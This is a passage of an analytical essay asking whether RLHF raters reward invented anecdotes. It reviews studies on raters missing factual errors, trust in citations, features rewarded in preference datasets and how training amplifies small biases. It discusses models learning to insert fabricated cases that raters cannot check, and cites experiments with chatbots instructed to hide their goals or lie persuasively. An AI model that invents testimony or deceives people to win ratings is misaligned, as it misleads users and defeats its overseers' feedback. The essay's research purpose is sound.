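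People can dislike a conversation that changes their minds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a newer model that used the information prompt. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice about it. Others first read a notice that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. These people found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder than people who saw only an "AI-generated" label did, and they reported arguing back more. Their support still rose by 6.3 points. A reward model trained on how much these people's beliefs changed would reward such messages, while one trained on their opinion of the conversation might penalize them.

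## Whether raters notice factual errors

The second premise of the argument is that raters often miss factual errors. If they caught the errors and marked the answers down, the false claims in persuasive answers would do little harm in training. But a rater can also notice an error and decide that the answer's other qualities outweigh it. For example, a rater who realises that Dennis is made up might still think his story makes good advice easier to follow. Experiments on raters need to distinguish missing an error from tolerating it, but many don't.

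### Ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how far overall quality scores reflect specific faults. They gave four language models three kinds of task: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and explaining how to do things. With some reference texts added, this produced 900 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer had any of ten faults:

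- harmful or offensive content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's limits, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request, such as changing a fact from the article in a summary
- self-contradiction

A separate group, who never saw this list, scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. When the people who had looked for errors also gave an overall score, their scores tracked the errors more closely than the separate group's did.

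Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each fault lowered the overall score, using a form of regression that drops factors with little predictive value. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request also lowered it, but by much less. Four faults had no measurable effect, probably because each appeared in fewer than 1% of answers.

The low weight on factual errors may partly reflect errors that the people scoring quality missed but the people marking faults caught, so it doesn't show that raters are indifferent to them. The marks for factual errors were also less reliable than those for refusals. Agreement between people marking the same answers was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

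In one attention check, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters scored these answers lower over 97% of the time, so they were reading them. But they also marked more factual errors in them, although moving an answer to a different prompt doesn't make it less accurate. The raters' bad overall impression apparently affected their judgement of the facts. A good impression of an engaging story could similarly lead raters to mark fewer errors, though the experiment didn't test that.

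### Confident and cautious answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 answers by giving the models hidden instructions to respond cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it very well. Other hidden instructions were to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. To estimate the true error rate, the three researchers marked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

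| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers. The crowdworkers caught at most 57% of the flawed answers in the cautious style, 21% with no style instruction and 9% in the assertive style, if all their marks were correct and the subset the researchers checked was typical.

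These ceilings are rough. The percentages suggest that the researchers checked only 50 to 60 answers in each style, so 24.6% is about 14 flawed answers and 12.5% about six. The researchers also knew what they were testing and don't claim their marks were unbiased. The crowd's figures combine several people's marks on each answer, so individual crowdworkers may have noticed more errors than these figures show. Even so, the crowd marked errors more than two-thirds less often in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers marked them more often.

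A third group rated how assertive each answer was, and these ratings correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Raters may reward assertiveness, or good answers may sound more assured. The question also asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and persuasive answers would probably score well anyway.

The evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive is preliminary. It comes mostly from comparing Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which the AI company Cohere tuned on preference scores without RLHF. Raters found Llama 2 more assertive at the same level of quality. But the two models also differ in size, training data and base model, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Command had also learned from human preferences, so the comparison can't show what happens without them. Hosking and colleagues suggest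 repeating the test on models with equivalent base models.

### Planted errors

Researchers who plant errors themselves know what a careful rater should find. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions and edited the results by hand. Some versions were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and others had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each type of answer came in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

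The minor errors were mainly wrong numbers and fabricated names. In an answer about stress, one version recommends meditation "guided by a professional like John Zen", who doesn't exist. A version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people whom the study calls experts, and two AI raters, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but weren't specialists in the questions' subjects. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A version with rating *R*<sub>A</sub> should beat one with rating *R*<sub>B</sub> with probability

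$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The table shows the correct long answer's expected win rate against flawed long answers, calculated from the ratings with this formula. A tie counts as half a win.

| Opponent of the correct answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
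| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Grammar mistakes, no factual errors | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |

Several major errors lowered crowdworkers' ratings about as much as bad grammar did. Crowdworkers also rated a long answer with several major errors above a short correct one, with an expected win rate of 58%. The experts and GPT-4 strongly preferred the short correct answer in that comparison, but GPT-4 favoured a long answer with several *minor* errors over the short correct one.

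The crowdworkers seem to have missed factual errors rather than given accuracy too little weight. In a follow-up, Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Among short answers, the correct version scored 963 for accuracy and the version with several major errors scored 955, a gap that implies crowdworkers would favour the correct version only slightly more often than not. Either they didn't recognise the errors or they weren't reading closely.

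A single minor error barely affected the experts' choices either. This matters more for invented cases, because a made-up name like John Zen counts as a minor error. But the results don't separate invented names from wrong numbers, and the versions differed in more than their errors. In the stress example, the correct and flawed answers give mostly different advice, so a rater could prefer the flawed one for its accurate parts. The expert figures also come from only 200 comparisons.

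### Convincing explanations

An answer that supports a false claim with plausible reasons can leave a reader worse off than no answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. Crowdworkers judged 59% correctly without help, 73% with ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and 74% with a short explanation by ChatGPT. They took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation.

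The average includes cases where ChatGPT's explanation reached the wrong verdict. In those cases, people who read the explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for people who had the passages. People who had both the explanation and the passages were right 43% of the time. They took as long as people who had only the passages, so they probably read the evidence, but it didn't fully offset the effect of the wrong explanation.

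Many participants said they trusted the explanation because it looked convincing or because they knew nothing about the topic. Raters are in a similar position when an answer argues for its own claims. A rater who knows little about migraines may judge a statement about a tablet partly by how well the surrounding text supports it, and Claire's recovery seems to support it.

False arguments can also do well on the qualities that helpfulness ratings capture. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models talked with 3,996 Americans, arguing for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. The models had permission to lie. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than those that debunked it. Training a chatbot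 with a reward model built on such ratings would favor the false arguments, though these participants were giving their impressions of a conversation and weren't told to check its claims.

### References that few people open

A reference suggests that a claim has a source, whether or not the source supports it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this by attaching links to a chatbot's answers at random. The 303 participants asked their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no references, some saw one or five relevant links, and others saw links from earlier participants' questions.

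Participants trusted answers with random links more than answers with no references, though less than answers with relevant links. Five links raised trust no more than one. Participants checked the links on only 9.77% of the answers that had them, and hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one with no links. The random links led to real pages on the wrong subject, which a quick look could reveal, whereas a made-up article with a plausible title would take longer to rule out.

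Votes cast by the general public in real use show a similar pattern. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with winning votes (coefficient 0.285), and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). The analysis is correlational, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for other reasons.

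Researchers voting on scientific questions are less easily swayed by citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on a similar website for scientific literature, found that answers with supporting citations tended to get more votes and answers with irrelevant ones fewer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that answers citing a wider range of sources did slightly better, but answers with more citations overall did slightly worse. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, 31 annotators who had or were working towards doctorates also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Both groups could open the sources, but most visitors to *Search Arena* could have clicked on a link too, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference from the public comes from that access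 and how much from expertise.

Signals of reliability seem to matter most when people can't otherwise tell whether an answer is right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) added sources or statements of confidence to chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. These additions slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct, which raters normally never do. Participants were also sceptical of medical answers whatever signals came with them, so the same rater might be warier of Claire than of Dennis.

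### Search tools, practice and time

The experiments from 2023 used older models, and many of their participants did little checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, provides the best recent measurement. It had 475 crowdworkers search the web to judge single sentences from real Gemini answers, and compared their judgements with trained fact-checkers' verdicts on 1,918 sentences.

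Individual crowdworkers agreed with the fact-checkers on 75.1% of sentences, and a majority vote of several crowdworkers agreed on 80.6%. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. In a later round, when the pool of crowdworkers had more practice, individual accuracy rose to 82.7%. Practice may not be the whole reason, because crowdworkers in that round's experiments also worked more slowly, completing about 13 sentences an hour compared with 25 in the first round.

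Money helped less than time or practice. On a harder subset of sentences, a bonus worth an hour's pay raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.9%, which wasn't statistically significant. But on the sentences that the AI rater had got wrong, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%.

These figures count correct judgments of both true and false sentences, so they don't measure how often people noticed errors. If 75% of the sentences were true, a crowdworker who marked every sentence as accurate would score 75% without catching an error. The results do show that motivated people with a search engine can do better than the crowds of 2023.

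The crowdworkers at Google DeepMind took about 2.4 minutes to check one sentence in the first round. At that speed, the raters who spent seven minutes choosing between two long answers could have checked about three sentences, even if they did nothing else. Preference raters must also decide which claims look suspicious while judging tone, structure and usefulness, whereas the crowdworkers knew which sentence to check and had no other task.

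Raters sometimes miss factual errors even when they have the evidence on hand. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked summaries from an earlier collection, using a language model to suggest possible errors, and found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that the collection had labelled as consistent with their source text. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be easy to see, despite a bonus for passing. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), better-prepared evaluators checked an AI judge's verdicts on long, researched answers, and 27 of their disagreements with it turned out to be their own mistakes.

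The second premise is therefore well supported for crowdworkers who judge whole answers quickly. The support is weaker for experienced raters who have search tools and enough time, and weakest when an AI rater does the checking.

### How often raters need to notice

Raters don't have to catch every invented case to stop rewarding them. Suppose that an answer with an invented case competes against a plain, accurate one. It wins with probability *w* if the rater doesn't notice the invention and *v* if the rater does. If raters notice a share *n* of the time, its overall win rate is

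$$P(\text{win}) = (1 - n)\,w + n\,v$$

Setting this to one half gives the break-even rate of noticing:

$$n^* = \frac{w - 0.5}{w - v}$$

In a hypothetical example, an answer containing an invented case wins 65% of comparisons when the rater misses the invention and 10% when the rater notices it. If raters notice it less than about 27% of the time (0.15 / 0.55), the answer wins more than half of its comparisons and training will favour it. This threshold depends heavily on the two assumed win rates.

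| Win rate if unnoticed | Win rate if noticed | Raters must notice at least |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | 27% |
| 55% | 10% | 11% |
| 65% | 40% | 60% |
| 65% | 55% | No rate is high enough |

If an invented story gives an answer only a small advantage, raters need to notice the invention only occasionally to offset it. But even frequent noticing may not be enough if they treat the invention as a small fault. Raters following Nvidia's guidelines could treat it that way, because they are supposed to weigh an error's impact.

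In the experiment on tone, the upper limits on how often raters noticed errors were 57% for cautious answers, 21% for answers with no style instruction and 9% for assertive answers. If raters noticed inventions at these rates, and an invented case won 65% of comparisons when they missed the invention and 10% when they noticed it, the case would win 34%, 53% and 60% of comparisons overall. At 60%, a well-fitted reward model would learn to add about 0.4 to the case's score. The assertive rate is probably the most relevant, because invented cases are usually told without hedging. "Claire may have had about eight attacks" would be less vivid.

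Taking a majority vote doesn't change the break-even rate. It helps when most raters are right, as it did at Google DeepMind, but when most miss the invention, they outvote the few who notice it. If three raters vote independently and the invented case has a 60% chance of winning each vote, it wins the majority about 65% of the time.

### A false date and an invented patient

Most of the errors in these experiments were easier to check than Claire's existence would be. If an answer says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, a quick search gives the correct year, 1889. A search for Claire would find nothing even if she existed, because private people's medical histories aren't normally online.

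Bayes' rule shows how little the rater learns. It multiplies the odds that a claim is false by how much likelier the search result is if the claim is false than if it is true:

$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid \text{no confirmation})}{P(\text{true} \mid \text{no confirmation})} = \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{no confirmation} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{no confirmation} \mid \text{true})}$$

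Suppose a rater initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a claim is false. If the claim is a famous building's opening date, a search might fail to confirm it 95% of the time when the date is false and 2% of the time when it is true. A failed search would then raise the rater's estimate from 30% to about 95%. For Claire, a search might fail every time if she is invented and 98% of the time if she is real. A failed search would leave the estimate at about 30%, so the rater would have spent time searching and learned almost nothing.

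Rating instructions can make factual errors harder to notice. Jain and colleagues told their raters that a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. This rule works well for claims about lakes or strawberries, but as worded, claims about Claire would also count as accurate. Raters could instead mark a sentence as "unsupported", which the analysis counted as inaccurate, so two careful raters could reach opposite verdicts about the same claim about Claire.

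Invented people are hardest to catch when they are ordinary, with common first names and private troubles. An invented professional is easier to check. Someone who runs stress-relief seminars would probably have a website, so finding no trace of John Zen or his business is some evidence that he doesn't exist. A similar search could expose a named doctor or a published case report that a chatbot invented.

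A rater can still become suspicious of Claire's story without searching. A language model has no patients, so it could know about her only from its training data, a retrieved page or the user. If the answer names no source and the user never mentioned her, a rater who understands this has good reason to doubt the story. But the rater must first think to ask where the case came from, and a fluent answer with correct medical advice gives little reason to ask. None of these experiments measured how often raters ask this.

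## Which features raters reward in preference datasets

Evidence for the third premise, that ratings reward vivid features, has to come from the ratings themselves. Researchers have studied several large public collections of ratings. They measure each answer's length, tone or layout, by counting words or having a language model label the answer, and then estimate how strongly each feature is associated with a better rating.

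### What people say they want and what they rate highly

One of these collections, PRISM, contains ratings by crowdworkers born in 75 countries. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), it focuses by design on controversial and value-laden subjects. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it to compare what 1,396 people said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models.

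Participants first rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Being factual and informative averaged 88.7, just below being helpful and relevant at 89.6. Being creative and inspiring, the closest item to vividness, averaged 69.8. Each participant then held about six conversations. In each, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

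Chen and colleagues modelled each rating as a sum:

$$s = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \varepsilon$$

The first term accounts for everything the answers in one conversation share, such as the prompt and how generously the rater tends to score. The terms μ and π adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen, and ε is the part left unexplained. Each β is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, with the other features held constant. The table gives eight of the twelve β values.

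| Feature of the answer | Rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repeated text) | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Warnings and caveats | +0.05 |
| Density of numbers and names | −0.51 |
| Refusals and statements such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with rater preference, although the survey had no question about it. Positive sentiment and phrases such as "great question" (+0.09) hardly mattered.

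The density score counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, as a rough measure of factual content. Participants may still have valued information despite the score's small negative weight. If two answers have the same density, the longer one contains more numbers and names, so part of the reward for length may be a reward for making more claims. The score also doesn't distinguish facts from inventions, since "34" and "Leeds" in Claire's story count the same as a real percentage. Still, if participants had strongly rewarded such details, a higher density of them should have raised an answer's rating.

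After each conversation, participants also judged how factual and informative their top-rated answer was. They rated longer answers as slightly more factual (a standardised association of 0.09), while the density of numbers and names had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01). Longer answers may have been more informative, or participants may have judged an answer accurate because they already liked it. Nobody checked the claims, so the data can't show which.

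Participants who said they cared more about facts than about other qualities didn't give any more weight to the density of numbers and names. They did tend to give higher ratings to models that other participants had judged factual. Their stated concern for facts was therefore reflected in their ratings, but it followed how factual the models seemed. An invented patient could raise an answer's rating by making it seem well informed.

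PRISM's answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, and a length limit cut off about 13% of them mid-sentence. In their written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who asked for longer answers wouldn't necessarily want more than 500 words. A story like Dennis's would take up most of a PRISM answer but only a small part of the long answers chatbots often give now.

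The analysis leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position together account for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raises this to 25.6%. The rest could include the effects of accuracy, personal opinion, chance and a taste for vivid writing.

### Predicting a choice from 23 labels

PRISM's features come from counting words and phrases, which works well for length but badly for qualities such as empathy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge such qualities instead. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness ratings that Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, more empathetic, more engaging and so on, or whether the two were equal. The researchers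 then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from 23 such features:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling, except that the difference in reward is a sum with one term for each feature.

Predictions based on the labels matched 71.3% of choices in unseen pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The labels therefore capture much of what makes these choices predictable, but a feature that occurs in only a few answers could be missing without noticeably lowering the accuracy.

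No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers when the other features were equal. But GPT-4 labelled which answers were truthful, so a plausible invention could have been labelled truthful.

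None of the labels covers emotion as such. "Empathetic" means that the answer understands the user's emotional state, which is different from moving the reader with someone else's troubles. "Engaging" is much closer to vividness, because GPT-4's instructions defined it as writing that can "captivate the reader's interest and imagination", and Nisbett and Ross defined vivid information in almost the same way. The 6-point limit applies to both labels, so either one alone raises an answer's chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal one to at most about 56%, a gain of at most about 0.24 on the reward scale.

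A good story could have a larger effect than that, because it changes several labels at once. Suppose, hypothetically, that being more engaging, entertaining, empathetic and persuasive each gave an answer a 53% chance of winning on its own. The weights add up in this model, so an answer with all four advantages would win about 62% of the time. The story could lose some of that advantage by also making the answer less concise and less relevant, which are labels too.

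Sharma and colleagues also tested whether crowdworkers prefer persuasive writing to the truth. They collected 266 popular misconceptions and, for each one, showed five crowdworkers a user who believed it and two possible replies. One reply explained why the user was wrong. The other argued for the misconception, and the researchers had chosen it from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness. The crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, tended to prefer the correction. They did so less reliably for the harder misconceptions, so persuasive falsehoods are more likely to win on subjects raters know little about.

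### What the public, experts and AI raters have in common

Anthropic's crowdworkers were judging the models of 2022. For newer answers, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed 10,000 conversations from Arena, the public voting website, recorded between June and August 2024. A language model judged which answer in each pair had more of each of 40 traits, and the researchers compared its judgements with the public's votes. They express the match as a "strength" between −1 and 1. Since a coin toss would agree with the voters half the time, it works out as

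$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times r$$

where *r* is the share of pairs in which the trait favours one answer, and *p* is the share of those pairs in which the voter chose that answer.

Voters most favoured structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). They least favoured conciseness (−0.09), an avoidant tone (−0.07), refusing to answer (−0.05) and admitting limits or uncertainty (−0.05). As in PRISM, voters liked long, well-organised answers and disliked evasive ones. The score for factual correctness is encouraging, but it relies on a language model to label which answer is more correct.

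The trait closest to invented cases is "more examples". If every pair differed in its use of examples, a strength of 0.10 would mean that the answer with more examples won 55% of the time. If only half the pairs differed, that answer would have won 60% of those pairs. But "examples" could include sample code, historical events and sentences in a grammar lesson, and the label doesn't record whether any of them is true. The result is therefore equally consistent with raters preferring cases like Claire's and with raters preferring examples that help.

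Other traits on the list describe tone, including expressing more emotion and being friendlier, more empathetic and more creative. None is among the five most or five least favoured, so their strengths all lie between about −0.03 and 0.10. Arena voters may mildly prefer emotional writing, but by this measure that preference can't be stronger than their preference for examples.

A second collection, MultiPref, contains 10,000 pairs, each rated by two experts, two non-experts and the AI model GPT-4 Turbo. Comparing the ratings suggests that expertise reduces raters' preference for surface features but does not eliminate it.

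| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI raters may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts. An AI rater that replaces people could then pass on a stronger preference for length than human raters have, although these figures come from one older model.

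*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, by Li and colleagues (2024), also compares human and AI raters. Chen and colleagues cite it, along with other work, as evidence that the two share several biases. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) breaks preferences down into factors such as length and fluency, and finds that models match people's preferences more closely when they judge text than when they write it. A model that writes many anecdotes therefore won't necessarily reward them when it judges text.

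All these studies are limited to features that the researchers thought of in advance. Movva and colleagues (2025) instead use software to find the features. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies their measure, which is how much a feature changes an answer's predicted win rate when length and the other features are held constant. It finds features with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks complex data down into recurring patterns. Eighteen of the patterns were clear enough to describe reliably in words. One was answering a sensitive request directly instead of refusing. Its effect on the predicted win rate was about four percentage points lower when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers than when people did. This method could in principle detect a preference for anecdotes without anyone looking for it, as long as anecdotes were common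 enough in the data to form a pattern.

### Do raters like warmth?

The argument about vivid stories depends on raters responding to feeling. Measuring whether they reward warmth tests this only indirectly, but researchers have studied warmth far more than storytelling.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how much an answer reads like something a particular person would say. They had the language model GPT-2 compute how probable the answer is after "he said" or "she said", and how probable it is after "it said":

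$$T = \log \frac{P(\text{answer after "he said" or "she said"})}{P(\text{answer after "it said"})}$$

A positive score means a more human-like tone, so "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below. Warmth was measured by comparing phrases such as "the friend said" and "the mentor said" with "the enemy said" and "the dictator said".

Across five preference datasets, including PRISM, Arena votes and Anthropic's data, the preferred answers were on average less human-like, less warm and more socially distant. One of the five, UltraFeedback, used AI raters. The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where preferred answers scored about 4% lower on human-likeness. Greetings were an exception, but their 3% difference in the other direction wasn't statistically significant.

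Length may explain part of this. Answers with a human-like tone tended to have fewer words and shorter sentences, and raters favour long answers. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, which controls for topic but not length. In a small experiment, they also had people compare a model's ordinary answers with those of a version trained to sound less human. People preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the ordinary one for 36%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

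The participants' comments are more relevant to invented testimony. One disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", since it has no feelings, and another objected to a chatbot pretending to care. Two pairs of responses that the researchers give as examples fit these complaints. In one, a model asked its age claimed to be 30 and lost to a model that said it was an AI without a physical form. In the other, a model responded to a request about legalising cannabis by reminiscing about Colorado, and its answer lost to a plain overview of the debate. Because the researchers chose these pairs to illustrate their measure, the pairs don't show how often raters punish false claims of experience. A chatbot's claim to be 30 is also much easier to recognise as false than Claire's story.

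The preference for honesty about being an AI also has limits. In PRISM, refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" were associated with lower ratings. If someone asks for a real patient's experience and the chatbot honestly replies that it has none to offer, raters might mark that reply down as a disclaimer and reward the one about Claire.

Other evidence suggests that a positive tone does win votes. According to Findeis and colleagues, LMArena, which runs the Arena website, introduced controls for formatting style in 2024 and for sentiment in 2025 because voters were giving them too much weight. LMArena would have had little reason to add the sentiment control if tone had not affected the rankings.

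In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena that differed from the public release. When Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts, the Arena version was more verbose (strength 0.97), was more enthusiastic (0.95) and used more personal pronouns (0.94). Strengths this high mean that each difference appeared in nearly every pair. If Meta tuned the Arena version to win votes, it must have expected enthusiasm to help. The comparison can't confirm that enthusiasm did help, because the traits appeared together and verbosity alone could have won the votes.

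These findings conflict less than they appear to because they concern different aspects of tone. A sentence can be positive without being intimate, as in "This approach works very well", and polite without being warm. In PRISM, Findeis and colleagues found that raters preferred politer and less casual answers, which fits the reserved tone that Cheng and colleagues describe. The subject also matters. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people favoured more empathetic language when they wanted emotional support. For example, a user frightened by migraines may welcome warmth that would irritate a user backing up a laptop.

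The evidence so far suggests that raters have no strong general preference for warmth or emotion. They reward length, structure and confidence more, and do so much more consistently across datasets.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of these analyses treat a rating as a stable preference, but the same person may choose differently on another day. Chen and colleagues cite two 2026 works that raise this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue in a position paper that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, and Keswani and colleagues study moral judgements that change over time.

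If the inconsistency is random, it makes real preferences look weaker. Suppose that raters truly prefer answers with a story *w* of the time, but choose at random in a share *q* of comparisons. The observed win rate is then

$$w_{\text{observed}} = (1 - q)\,w + 0.5\,q$$

If stories won 60% of comparisons when raters chose deliberately, but raters chose at random in 30% of all comparisons, stories would win only 57% overall. A reward model trained on those votes would also learn the weaker preference, so random inconsistency both hides the harm and reduces it. Systematic inconsistency is worse because more votes don't correct it. If tired or hurried raters relied more on length or a good opening, collecting more votes under the same conditions would measure the bias more precisely but not reduce it.

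Chen and colleagues split each PRISM participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated from each half how much that person valued each feature. The two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations produced similarly low correlations even when people's tastes were stable, because six conversations are too few to measure one person's taste. An analysis that pooled everyone's data did find lasting differences between people, especially in how much they valued length.

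On the scale used in that analysis, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, all else being equal. People might differ at least as much over anecdotes. A reward model trained on everyone's votes would learn the average preference, so the minority who strongly dislike stories like Dennis's would still get them.

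Asking raters for their reasons doesn't solve the problem. In PRISM, participants' reasons matched their impressions of the answer, such as finding it factual, much more closely than they matched any measured feature. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts the reasons behind choices into 21 categories. In its human study, participants read which answer most people prefer, then tick the reasons why. This shows which explanations sound right to people, but someone swayed by Claire's story might sincerely tick a category such as clarity or usefulness.

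### A feature that nobody labelled

None of these studies directly measures whether raters reward stories or invented cases. Chen and colleagues' twelve features do not include either, and neither do Sharma and colleagues' labels. The closest feature that Findeis and colleagues report is "more examples." The third premise is therefore well supported for length and confidence, weakly supported for emotional tone, and untested for stories and invented cases, which matter most here.

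A strong preference for stories could easily go unnoticed in such data. Suppose that in 5% of Arena pairs, only one answer tells a story about a person, and that this answer wins 70% of the time. The preference's strength would be (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 0.05, or 0.02, far below that of verbosity. Yet a well-fitted reward model would add ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the score of an answer with a story. A language model trained to score well could then tell stories much more often than the answers in the original data did.

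Labelling the stories would be fairly easy. The software that Findeis and colleagues released accepts new traits, so a researcher could have a language model mark which answer tells a story about a particular person and compare the marks with the votes. If 5% of 10,000 pairs included such a story, those 500 pairs would be enough to estimate the stories' win rate to within about four percentage points. Finding out which of the people exist would be much harder, for the same reasons that raters can't check whether Claire exists.

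Even a clear association between stories and votes would not show that raters reward the stories themselves. Better models might use more stories and also give better advice, and raters might be voting for the advice. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting for which model wrote each answer, but answers from the same model also vary in quality.

Adjusting for too many features causes the opposite error, understating the effect of stories. If raters prefer answers with stories because they are more engaging, an analysis that holds engagement constant will show no effect from the stories, even though deleting one would lower the answer's rating. Dennis's story also makes the answer longer, and raters like longer answers, so holding length constant removes one of the ways the story may help.

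An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, as Wu and Aji did with errors. Raters would compare plain advice on backing up a laptop with the same advice plus a true story, an invented one, a labelled hypothetical, or a dull paragraph of equal length. If the stories beat the dull paragraph, raters would be rewarding more than length. If the true and invented stories also won equally often, the ratings would not reward a model for using a true story instead of an invented one.

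## How training enlarges a small bias in the ratings

Judging by the votes, any preference raters have for stories seems slight or limited to a few kinds of answer. The fourth premise is that training passes this preference on to the model and enlarges it, so that the model habitually tells stories even though the preference is hardly visible in the ratings. This could happen at two stages. The reward model may learn a cruder preference than the raters had, and training the language model to raise its reward score may then go further than any rater would want.

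### Credit by association

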